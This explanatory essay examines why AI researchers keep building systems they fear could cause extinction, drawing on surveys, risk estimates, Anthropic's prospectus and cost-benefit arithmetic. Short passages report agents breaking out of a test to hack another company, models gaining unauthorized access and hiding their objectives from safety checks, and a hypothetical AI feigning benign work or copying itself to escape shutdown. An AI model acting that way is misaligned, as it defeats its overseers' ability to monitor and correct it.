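# Why AI researchers keep building technology they think could be catastrophic

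## AI researchers who fear the technology they build

Some of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems say the technology could kill everyone or escape human control, yet they keep building it. They include company founders, chief scientists and salaried staff. Critics suspect greed or showmanship. Many of the researchers answer that if they stopped, someone less careful would continue the work.

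The question reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning about the technology and colleagues who were staying agreed with him. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to act as people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a vastly more capable AI safe. He was referring to future systems, and *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considered the current risks low.

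Two days after the resignation, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* why people at these companies are building something they think could destroy the world. He noted that most of those who publish warnings about this danger "just go back to work" and then announce faster progress in a tone close to bragging.

### Terms

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more. It includes Coxon's field, pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Safety research is meant to keep AI systems under control and acting as intended. The part concerned with giving a system the right aims is called alignment.

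Safety research is hard to separate in practice from research on making AI more capable, because the same work can do both. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that progress on alignment has been closely tied to general progress in AI. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. It counts as an advance in alignment, and it was also key to making the first AI assistants.

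Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is an AI that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in almost every field that matters. That definition, quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the word familiar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its founders, gives a more concrete description in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He pictures a system that works alone on a task for days or weeks and has no body, but can run robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Pachocki adds that an AI could become very dangerous by overtaking people at enough things, even if it doesn't overtake them at everything.

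P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports several such figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei has given 25%, but for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Both are also personal judgments about something that has never happened. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* makes the same point about Hubinger's estimate and adds that some serious researchers put the figure at effectively zero.

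### Why some researchers expect to lose control

The fear begins with how developers make AI systems, which are "grown more than designed", in Pachocki's words. Developers repeat a simple optimization step an enormous number of times, and nobody can fully describe the overall behavior of the resulting system. They then train it to behave well, mainly in two ways. One is to reward conduct that fits a written set of principles, usually with another AI as the judge. This works in the average case but can fail in situations unlike those in training. The other is to draw on the better-behaved parts of the material the model first learned from. That influence can fail when later training pushes the model toward very hard goals, because the model may learn to distort its reasoning until the goal seems permitted. When OpenAI agents broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face,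 Pachocki reports that they respected a limit on manipulating people but overstepped other limits.

Greater capability makes these faults harder to catch. OpenAI has relied on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, but Pachocki says this check is weakening, partly because newer models can do much more without writing anything down. AI systems may also come to do most AI research themselves, each building a stronger successor. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could leave people little time to find a fault before the next system inherits it.

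Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, argued in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not care about people and might wipe them out while pursuing something else, since most goals could make use of resources that people now use. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that believers consider an engineered plague the most plausible route to extinction, with nuclear war second. He answers the objection that someone would switch the machine off by arguing that an AI able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to another data center. Goedecke himself remains torn, and today's language models seem to him much more human-like than the alien minds in the old scenarios.

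### The builders' warnings, 2015 to 2026

In his February 2015 post, Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that "there'll be great companies" in the meantime. Galef (2015) recorded the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, along with Altman's view that the American president should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research. Altman co-founded OpenAI later that year.

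On May 30, 2023, a nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and Meta's leaders did not. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* page also lists many signatories a step below the chief executives, including OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, and two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI. The statement contains no probability and no request that anybody stop, so signatories could continue capabilities research without breaking a promise.

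Altman's later remarks mix fear with confidence. Stanford eCorner's *Smart AI and Society* (2024) summarizes an exchange in which a student audience asked him whether something smarter than any human scared him. He said that of course it did, and that it would be a bad sign if it didn't. He also expected smarter tools to do more good than bad. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, he predicted that advanced AI would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. That month he also said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

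Amodei's warnings grew sharper during 2026. In January he dismissed the more sensational talk of doom as close to religion or science fiction, but wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he had moved from managing the risk to calling for a slowdown, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that we "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalled that years before he founded Anthropic he had faced the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all" (Amodei, 2026).

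Pachocki, who had signed the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published his essay on September 6, 2026. He judged that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Over the same holiday weekend, OpenAI described how it was using AI to accelerate its own research (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On August 28, the company had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

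### The tension as three claims

A researcher in this position appears to accept three things:

1. This work may cause a catastrophe.
2. People should not contribute to catastrophes.
3. I do this work.

A researcher can believe that AI may kill everyone, hold that nobody should do work that will kill everyone, and still build AI without contradiction, because the catastrophe may not happen. The conflict arises if the rule also forbids work with a serious chance of killing everyone. Most people seem to hold some rule of that kind. Axios points out that almost nobody would accept a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A researcher who believes in the danger, accepts the stricter rule and does the work anyway is acting against their own judgment, which philosophers call weakness of will or *akrasia*.

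Every other explanation weakens one of the claims. Researchers may believe only faintly in the danger, or may expect it so far in the future that today's work seems harmless. They may also think the field is dangerous without thinking that their own work adds to the danger. A researcher who expects that someone equally able would otherwise fill the job can believe that AI development may kill everyone and still deny that joining the team makes that more likely. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and says that the size of the risk depends on how people build the technology. On that view, a careful builder might lower the danger by taking part.

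Researchers may also make exceptions to the rule against building technology that could be catastrophic, since few people hold it absolutely. Someone may think that cures for major diseases justify a certain risk, or that if they refused, worse people would do the work. Amodei expresses both thoughts in his September essay, writing that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or places it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

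Safety staff can dispute that "I do this work" applies to them. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and also backed Coxon in public, wrote that he does safety research there because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. He would say that his job is different from the dangerous one. The more his results also help Anthropic build stronger models, the weaker that distinction becomes, and Pachocki's account of the overlap suggests that such help is common.

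### Founders, senior researchers, engineers and safety staff

The three claims apply more strongly to some people than to others, because their rewards and influence differ. A founder who still runs an AI company decides what it trains and when it releases a model, and usually owns a large share of the company. Dave Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. "Someone else would do my job" is a weak excuse for a founder, because someone else might have built a different company or none at all.

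Senior researchers direct large amounts of computing power but do not have final authority. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improving AI because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", and in the next paragraph he declines to say that greatly accelerating such research is the right choice for the field as a whole. He is describing what a company must do to keep its position, not what he would want everyone to do.

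An ordinary engineer can change very little by leaving an AI company. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the danger of superintelligence, describes a hypothetical engineer who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone but that their own work makes no real difference. The engineer may be right about their own work even if thousands of colleagues reason the same way and together build superintelligence. Safety staff have another reason to stay, because the systems they want to make safe are inside the company.

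Marks also reports that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one insider's impression, not a survey result. If it is accurate, it is evidence against the simple idea that large rewards reduce fear, because the people with the most to gain would be the most afraid. The reason for their fear would still be unclear. It could be that senior staff see unreleased models earlier than others do, or that people who were worried from the start founded some of these companies.

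Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it and felt "locked in a race to get there first", in words Nolan quotes. If he is right, disbelief in the danger better explains why people at OpenAI keep building the technology, and fear of careless rivals better explains why people at Anthropic do.

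### The proposed explanations

People close to the labs have offered their own explanations. Marks cites commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers are in the race. Goedecke stresses the hope that an aligned superintelligence could save humanity and the expectation that the first lab to build one could stop all the others. The website of *If Anyone Builds It* begins with the cynical explanation that others will build the technology anyway, so researchers might as well get rich before they die. It acknowledges some truth in this but warns that such reasoning often oversimplifies real psychology.

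Taken one at a time, the main explanations are these:

- The researcher doubts the danger, thinks it remote or exaggerates it for effect, and so hardly holds the first claim at all.
- The researcher believes in the danger but weighs only their own possible gains and losses, which leaves the rule against endangering others out of the sum.
- Pay and company shares make staying so valuable that the researcher sets the rule aside, or breaks it knowingly.
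- The researcher wants a share of the power that advanced AI will bring, and puts that ahead of the rule.
- Curiosity, recognition and a career built on this one skill hold the researcher in place, sometimes against their own judgment.
- The researcher stays for unselfish reasons, believing that the benefits justify the risk or that careful people should build what somebody will build anyway (the safer-hands argument), and so makes an exception to the rule or concludes that their own work lowers the danger.
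- Self-interest works on belief itself: through motivated reasoning, which judges welcome and unwelcome arguments by different standards, the researcher sincerely comes to see a smaller danger or a wider exception than they would if they had nothing to gain.

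## How much danger AI researchers believe in

If most people who build AI think it is safe, their decision to keep building it needs little explanation, and the talk of extinction comes from a minority who are either worried or seeking attention. Surveys can partly test this idea, but the best-known ones cover AI researchers in general, and frontier lab staff are a small and unusual part of that group.

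### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled machine-learning researchers. Nolan reports that the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When AI Impacts asked specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to such an outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Either the more specific wording changed people's answers or different people answered the two questions.

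Researchers' estimates vary widely around the typical answer. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. AI Impacts sent the survey to thousands of researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field warns that results from even a few years ago may no longer hold, partly because the release of ChatGPT changed researchers' view of how fast AI was approaching human ability.

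Field's own survey is newer but much smaller. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) answered. Most of those invited had written NeurIPS papers, and about 100 were doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers who answered came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also belonged to. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The wording of the question matters here too. Of the 111 respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. The two shares add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, because a danger can deserve attention and still be exaggerated. But quoting only one of the results could make the respondents look alarmed or dismissive,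 depending on which was chosen.

Average answers also differed by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers (10 people) | Academics (73) | Industry (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

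The industry group was the most inclined to call the risks overstated and to want AGI as fast as possible (36%, compared with 23% of academics). This is only weak evidence that the people building AI mostly don't fear it, because the group had just 18 members and was open to any engineer or researcher in the AI industry. It may not have included anyone from a frontier lab.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as keeping themselves running, or knew only the name. Field concludes that better communication should start with these basic concepts. But skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to learn the terms. In either case,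 unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for people who work in the same office as an alignment team.

AI experts give more optimistic answers to broader questions. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 15% expected a negative one. An expert could expect a positive effect and still put the chance of extinction at 10%, much as a patient can expect an operation to go well while knowing that one in ten patients dies.

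### Staff at the frontier labs

Anthropic polled its employees from August 9 to 12, 2026, and 1,334 answered, roughly a quarter of the workforce based on the headcount of more than 5,000 that Nolan gives for November. The company's economists compared their answers with those of 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

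Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean-language summary, lists the poll's five subjects: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and how easily displaced workers will find new jobs. The poll did not measure fear of extinction. The economists also fed the answers into a growth model, and the median employee's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030. Because the model produced that rate from answers about work and technology, the rate is not evidence that the employees are optimistic about humanity's survival.

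The poll does weaken one version of the simple explanation, in which researchers accept the danger but think it is too far off to matter. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that AGI was too distant to be worth worrying about. Few Anthropic employees who expect Nobel-level AI within four years can take much comfort in that view, though they may still think such an AI would be safe. The poll also has ordinary weaknesses. It was internal, its results were not weighted for who chose to respond, and it had no "don't know" option, although employees could skip questions.

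The evidence about how much danger researchers believe in comes mostly from individuals. Hubinger's "we" and Marks's statement about what "AI developers" believe are claims about colleagues, but both lead safety teams and probably talk most with people who share their concerns. The July letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development is somewhat broader evidence, since more than 1,300 frontier lab employees had signed it by the time Nolan wrote in September. Their signatures show worry about the pace of AI, but not how likely they think extinction is.

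Hiring may explain much of the difference in belief between labs. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, and that most early employees came from the AI safety community. A company that recruits from that community will employ many people who fear AI, whatever the real level of danger. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep this culture as it has grown. Beliefs probably vary by when someone joined as well as by company, and it would be a mistake to treat an alarmed alignment researcher at Anthropic as typical of engineers at Meta or Google.

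### What a stated 10% can mean

The simplest way to read a probability is as a betting rate. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of an event at 10% should be willing to pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. When a forecaster makes many estimates, people can also check them against what happened. It should rain on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. Neither test works for human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings and there are no past cases to count. People can still use the number to make decisions. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

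Inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about ...", as Axios puts it. The speaker means something closer to "I can't rule this out". One good research result or one bad accident might move such an estimate to 2% or to 40%, whereas a single spin wouldn't change anyone's estimate of the odds at roulette. This uncertainty doesn't make the danger smaller, because a better-informed estimate could be higher or lower. But it does give researchers a reason to put off drastic decisions until they know more, and so to keep working despite an alarming estimate.

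A stated probability can also reflect a group norm. Among people who discuss AI risk constantly, an answer of zero may sound naive and 99% fanatical, so a newcomer might settle on 10% or 20% without calculating anything. The computer scientist Cal Newport suspects something similar in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, where he attributes the labs' outlook to a shared ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. Newport has no formal ties to Silicon Valley and doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. The best-known public estimates do cluster between 10% and 25%, including Elon Musk's figure of up to 20%. But the researchers whom AI Impacts polled in 2022 were a much wider group, and their typical answers of 5% and 10% were not far below. A norm inside the labs can't easily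 explain those answers, unless people tend to say 5% or 10% when they mean "unlikely but possible".

Researchers' estimates also cover different events. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction, and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he worries about it happening through recursive self-improvement. Amodei's also covers lesser disasters, though some later accounts present it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, gave a conditional forecast. He expects that if people build superintelligence without much better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and "then most people could die", as Axios quotes him. Someone can be nearly certain that this forecast is right and still have a low p(doom), because they expect that alignment will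 improve in time or that nobody will build superintelligence until it does.

### Extinction talk as marketing

A more cynical explanation is that the people building AI don't believe their own warnings. Warning that a machine could end the world implies that it is very powerful, which may impress customers and investors. A company that talks openly about the danger also looks more responsible than its rivals. And fear may lead to regulation that suits large companies, such as licenses or compulsory tests that small competitors can't afford.

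When Hubinger published his estimate weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares, many people took it for a blunder or for calculated "fear marketing", according to Axios. An article on the website The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually little downside, because naming the danger set the company apart from its competitors. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, accuses the technology companies of exploiting old stories about intelligent machines and promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding. But he writes that the campaign has succeeded so well that the people behind it "now seem to believe this myth themselves". If he is right, marketing may explain how the belief spread, but the people who hold it are sincere, and it still conflicts with their work.

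The timing of the warnings counts against the idea that companies invented the fear in order to sell AI. Ball himself points to Bostrom's 2014 book and to similar warnings from Stephen Hawking. Altman's 2015 post is weaker evidence than Bostrom's book because it came only months before OpenAI was founded, but he had no AI product to advertise at the time.

Unscripted conversations with staff are better evidence of what they believe than press statements. The journalist Kevin Roose spent time at Anthropic in 2023 and found that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). Roose compared himself to a food writer at a fashionable new restaurant where the kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. These conversations are weaker evidence than private letters would be, because employees know that a reporter may print what they say.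 Still, a whole staff would have found it hard to keep up an act through so many unscripted conversations.

People who have left the companies have less reason to promote them. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. In September 2026 he told the BBC program *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", Ball reports. Coxon gave his warning as he quit. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed", a claim that would not help market an AI company. Former employees can have interests of their own, and Adler co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, but those are different from the interests described in the marketing theory.

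If the aim was friendly regulation, the results so far look poor. Axios reported that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would affect the frontier labs first. Fear of AI has also become a commercial problem. Before Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the company would list public hostility among its key business risks. These results don't prove that friendly regulation wasn't the aim, since a strategy can backfire.

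The theory also has an internal problem. The State of AI notes that Anthropic's reputation for safety drew Coxon to the company. If talk of extinction works as a recruiting message, even a cynical founder who uses it will fill the company with people who believe it, including some who will later run its research teams.

### The risk warning in Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

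The list of risks in Anthropic's IPO filing was unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it filled 93 pages of the 335-page document. SpaceX's list took up 38 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's list at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Length alone means little, because much of the text concerns ordinary matters such as computing contracts and keeping key staff.

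Some of Anthropic's disclosures are hard to explain as attempts to make its products attractive to buyers. The company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests, though it found no evidence that they were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophic incident.

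A prospectus is stronger evidence than an interview because investors can sue if it misstates or omits something important. The regulator does not vouch for its accuracy, as the notice on the cover states, so it is largely the threat of lawsuits that keeps companies honest. A company may face years of litigation for leaving out a real danger but will seldom suffer for listing a far-fetched one, so lawyers tend to include anything that might matter. Extinction would have been especially hard to leave out after Anthropic's chief executive and senior staff had discussed it in public. The warning is good evidence that the company considered the danger too serious to omit, but it gives almost no indication of how likely its executives think it is.

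Some critics thought the filing too calm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company has little to tell the rest of the public about the risks they face. If their readings are fair, Anthropic muted the subject when it most needed to impress investors, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. The founders' letter in the same filing fits the theory better. Ortutay quotes the founders calling AI "so powerful" that people can use it "for ill as well as good", and Anthropic presented the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks. Commercial motives may well shape when and how a company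 talks about danger, but that doesn't settle whether its researchers believe in it.

### Who faces the conflict

Some people who build AI face no conflict because they don't expect it to cause a catastrophe. Field cites Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, as someone who puts the probability at effectively zero. Many academics and ordinary industry engineers seem closer to his view than to Hubinger's, and if Coxon described OpenAI correctly, so are a good number of people there.

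Even a 1% chance that everyone dies means 80 million expected deaths, and a 5% chance means 400 million. A researcher who calls the risks overstated may still put the probability in that range. Weak belief explains why researchers keep working only if they think the probability is close to zero, or if they repeat a number without using it to make decisions.

The conflict between what researchers believe and what they build looks real at Anthropic and among the more senior people at OpenAI, such as Pachocki. It is less direct for safety staff such as Hubinger and Marks. It is strongest for a capabilities researcher who privately accepts a risk estimate like Hubinger's, and for a chief executive like Amodei, who has published his own estimate and decides what the company trains next. Anthropic's staff poll doesn't show how many capabilities researchers privately accept such an estimate.

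## When a risk to everyone can look worth taking to one person

A capabilities researcher who accepts an estimate like Hubinger's expects at least a 10% chance of dying in the catastrophe along with everyone else. Even so, staying in the job can be in a selfish researcher's interest, because one person's resignation barely changes that person's chance of survival, while staying can bring large and immediate rewards.

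### A cost that falls mostly on other people

An externality is a harm from someone's action that falls on other people. The owner of a factory that pollutes a river keeps the profits, while people downstream bear most of the damage. Katja Grace applied this idea to extinction in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). If humanity went extinct, the person who took the risk would be one of about eight billion people to die. Anyone who counts only their own loss will take more risk than is good for humanity, even if they would hate to see it end.

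In one of Grace's examples, someone must either deploy the largest AI model yet or try to call the project off. They believe models will threaten humanity at some size, but see only a 1% chance that this one is dangerous. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so avoiding the 1% risk is worth less to them than a tenth of their career. They would lose more than that by calling off the project, so they deploy the model.

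Part of the argument is now dated. Grace wrote in 2022 that in many scenarios the disaster would come decades after the decisions that caused it, leaving plenty of time to enjoy the rewards. Hubinger, however, is worried about the next ten years. A researcher who shares that worry expects less time to enjoy them, but almost all the harm from a catastrophe would still fall on other people.

### What one researcher adds to the risk

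Suppose one researcher's work raises the chance of extinction by one in a million. The number is only an illustration, since nobody can measure the real one. To price the danger, take $10 million per life, the approximate American figure that the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

- The researcher's own expected loss is a millionth of $10 million, or $10.
- The expected loss to all eight billion people, at the same value per life, is $80 billion.

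A purely selfish person would do the work for any benefit worth more than $10. If they also think someone else would do it otherwise, they would do it for even less.

The researcher's p(doom) doesn't appear in this calculation, because quitting removes only the risk that the researcher adds. If 10,000 people share equal responsibility for a 10% chance of extinction, each adds one chance in 100,000, at a private cost of $100. If they all raise their estimate to 50%, the private cost rises to $500, which is still trivial next to a professional salary. A high p(doom) is therefore a poor guide to whether a selfish person will quit.

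A founder's choices matter more. If founding a company raises the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, the founder's own expected loss is $100,000 at the same value per life. That figure is probably too low because, as Jones points out, people value their lives more as they get richer. A founder who valued their life at $1 billion would have an expected loss of $10 million, which may still be small compared with a large stake in a successful AI company.

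However, even slight concern for strangers can change the result of the selfish calculation. If the first researcher cares about each stranger one-thousandth as much as about themselves, they would value the strangers' share of the loss at $80 million. At one-millionth, they would value it at $80,000. So the externality can explain the behavior of someone who gives strangers almost no weight, or whose concern doesn't grow with the number of people in danger. Many people may be closer to the second description. As evidence of how people weigh strangers, AI Impacts notes that they rarely give large amounts of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it.

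As a group, even selfish people have good reason to pay for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, it makes sense to spend at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even ignoring the welfare of future generations. Each person would gain if everyone paid, but nobody gains much by paying alone. A selfish researcher could therefore sincerely support an enforced slowdown for all competitors at once, and keep working until it began.

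### Betting on a much longer life

Some people want superintelligence because they hope it will cure aging before they die. For them, the question is whether they would be better off if somebody built it, regardless of their own role.

Take a person with 40 years left to live who expects 1,000 years if AI succeeds and immediate death if it fails. If only the expected number of years matters, and *p* is the chance of failure, the gamble is worth taking when:

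(1 − *p*) × 1,000 > 40

This holds for any risk below 96%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a similar calculation for the average person alive today. He assumes that advanced medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 years on average, and the highest acceptable risk would be 97%. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better analogy than Russian roulette, because people will die anyway if they don't build superintelligence.

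Bostrom's calculation covers the interests of everyone now alive, not just one person's, and leaves out people not yet born. He writes that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But a selfish person can use the same arithmetic to weigh only their own interests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarized Bostrom's argument for readers of his newsletter (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*).

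There is some evidence that people want AI sooner for their own benefit. One writer on AI safety reports hearing from several people that they want faster AI because it improves their own chance of living forever, and suspects that others hide the same motive behind more public-spirited reasons. This account is secondhand and offers little evidence of how common the motive is. Jaime Sevilla, the director of the research group Epoch AI, wrote in a public post, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI," and added that an earlier arrival might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. He put the chance that AI turns out badly for people overall at 15% and said that the decision to take such a risk shouldn't be his alone. Epoch AI mainly studies AI progress, so his view isn't direct evidence of what staff at frontier labs think.

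The hope of a longer life better explains why a researcher would oppose a slowdown than why they would do the work themselves. If AI cures aging, people who never worked on it will presumably benefit too. A healthy 25-year-old whose work brought superintelligence forward by a day would raise their own chance of living to see it by only about two in a million. One person's contribution changes too little to provide a strong selfish reason for taking the job, just as it does for quitting.

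### Why the acceptable risk shrinks

The 96% limit depends on assuming that the 900th year of life is as valuable as the next one, and that the only choice is between superintelligence now and never. The limit falls quickly without those assumptions. The table changes each one separately for the person with 40 years left.

| Assumption | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| Only expected years count, and success brings 1,000 years | 96% |
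| The value of a life grows with the square root of its length | 80% |
| The person discounts future years at 3% a year | 44% |
| Success brings only 20 extra years | 33% |
| The person can wait while safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year | 18% |

Bostrom observes that few people would let a coin flip decide whether they die today or live twice as long. Someone who refuses that bet values extra years less as they accumulate. The square root is one simple way to describe this preference. Bostrom uses a gentler curve based on health research, which would put the limit here at about 91%. He also considers the view that a life is complete at around seventy, so that later years add little. Someone who believed this would have much less reason to gamble, but Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80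 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

If only years of life count, concern for family changes the result less than one might expect, because the family would also live longer. A child with 70 years left has a limit of 93%. But a parent may care most that the child grows up, and might think that no number of later centuries could make up for a serious chance of losing that. Love for elderly parents is a reason to move sooner, since they may not survive a delay. Bostrom suggests that the two concerns may roughly cancel out across the population.

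The option of waiting makes the biggest difference. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of it in the coming year, leaving 18%. Someone who waits gains two percentage points of safety. In Bostrom's model, they also have a 2.5% chance of dying of something else that year, which costs them a long life only in the 80% of cases where AI would have succeeded. That cost is also about two points, so the two nearly balance. The general formula for the best delay is:

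*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after superintelligence. If the result is zero or less, the person should want superintelligence immediately. The best delay is about eight months if the starting risk is 20%, and more than nine years if it is 50%. If safety research makes no progress, waiting does not reduce the risk, and under Bostrom's model an immediate launch is the best choice even at a risk of 95%.

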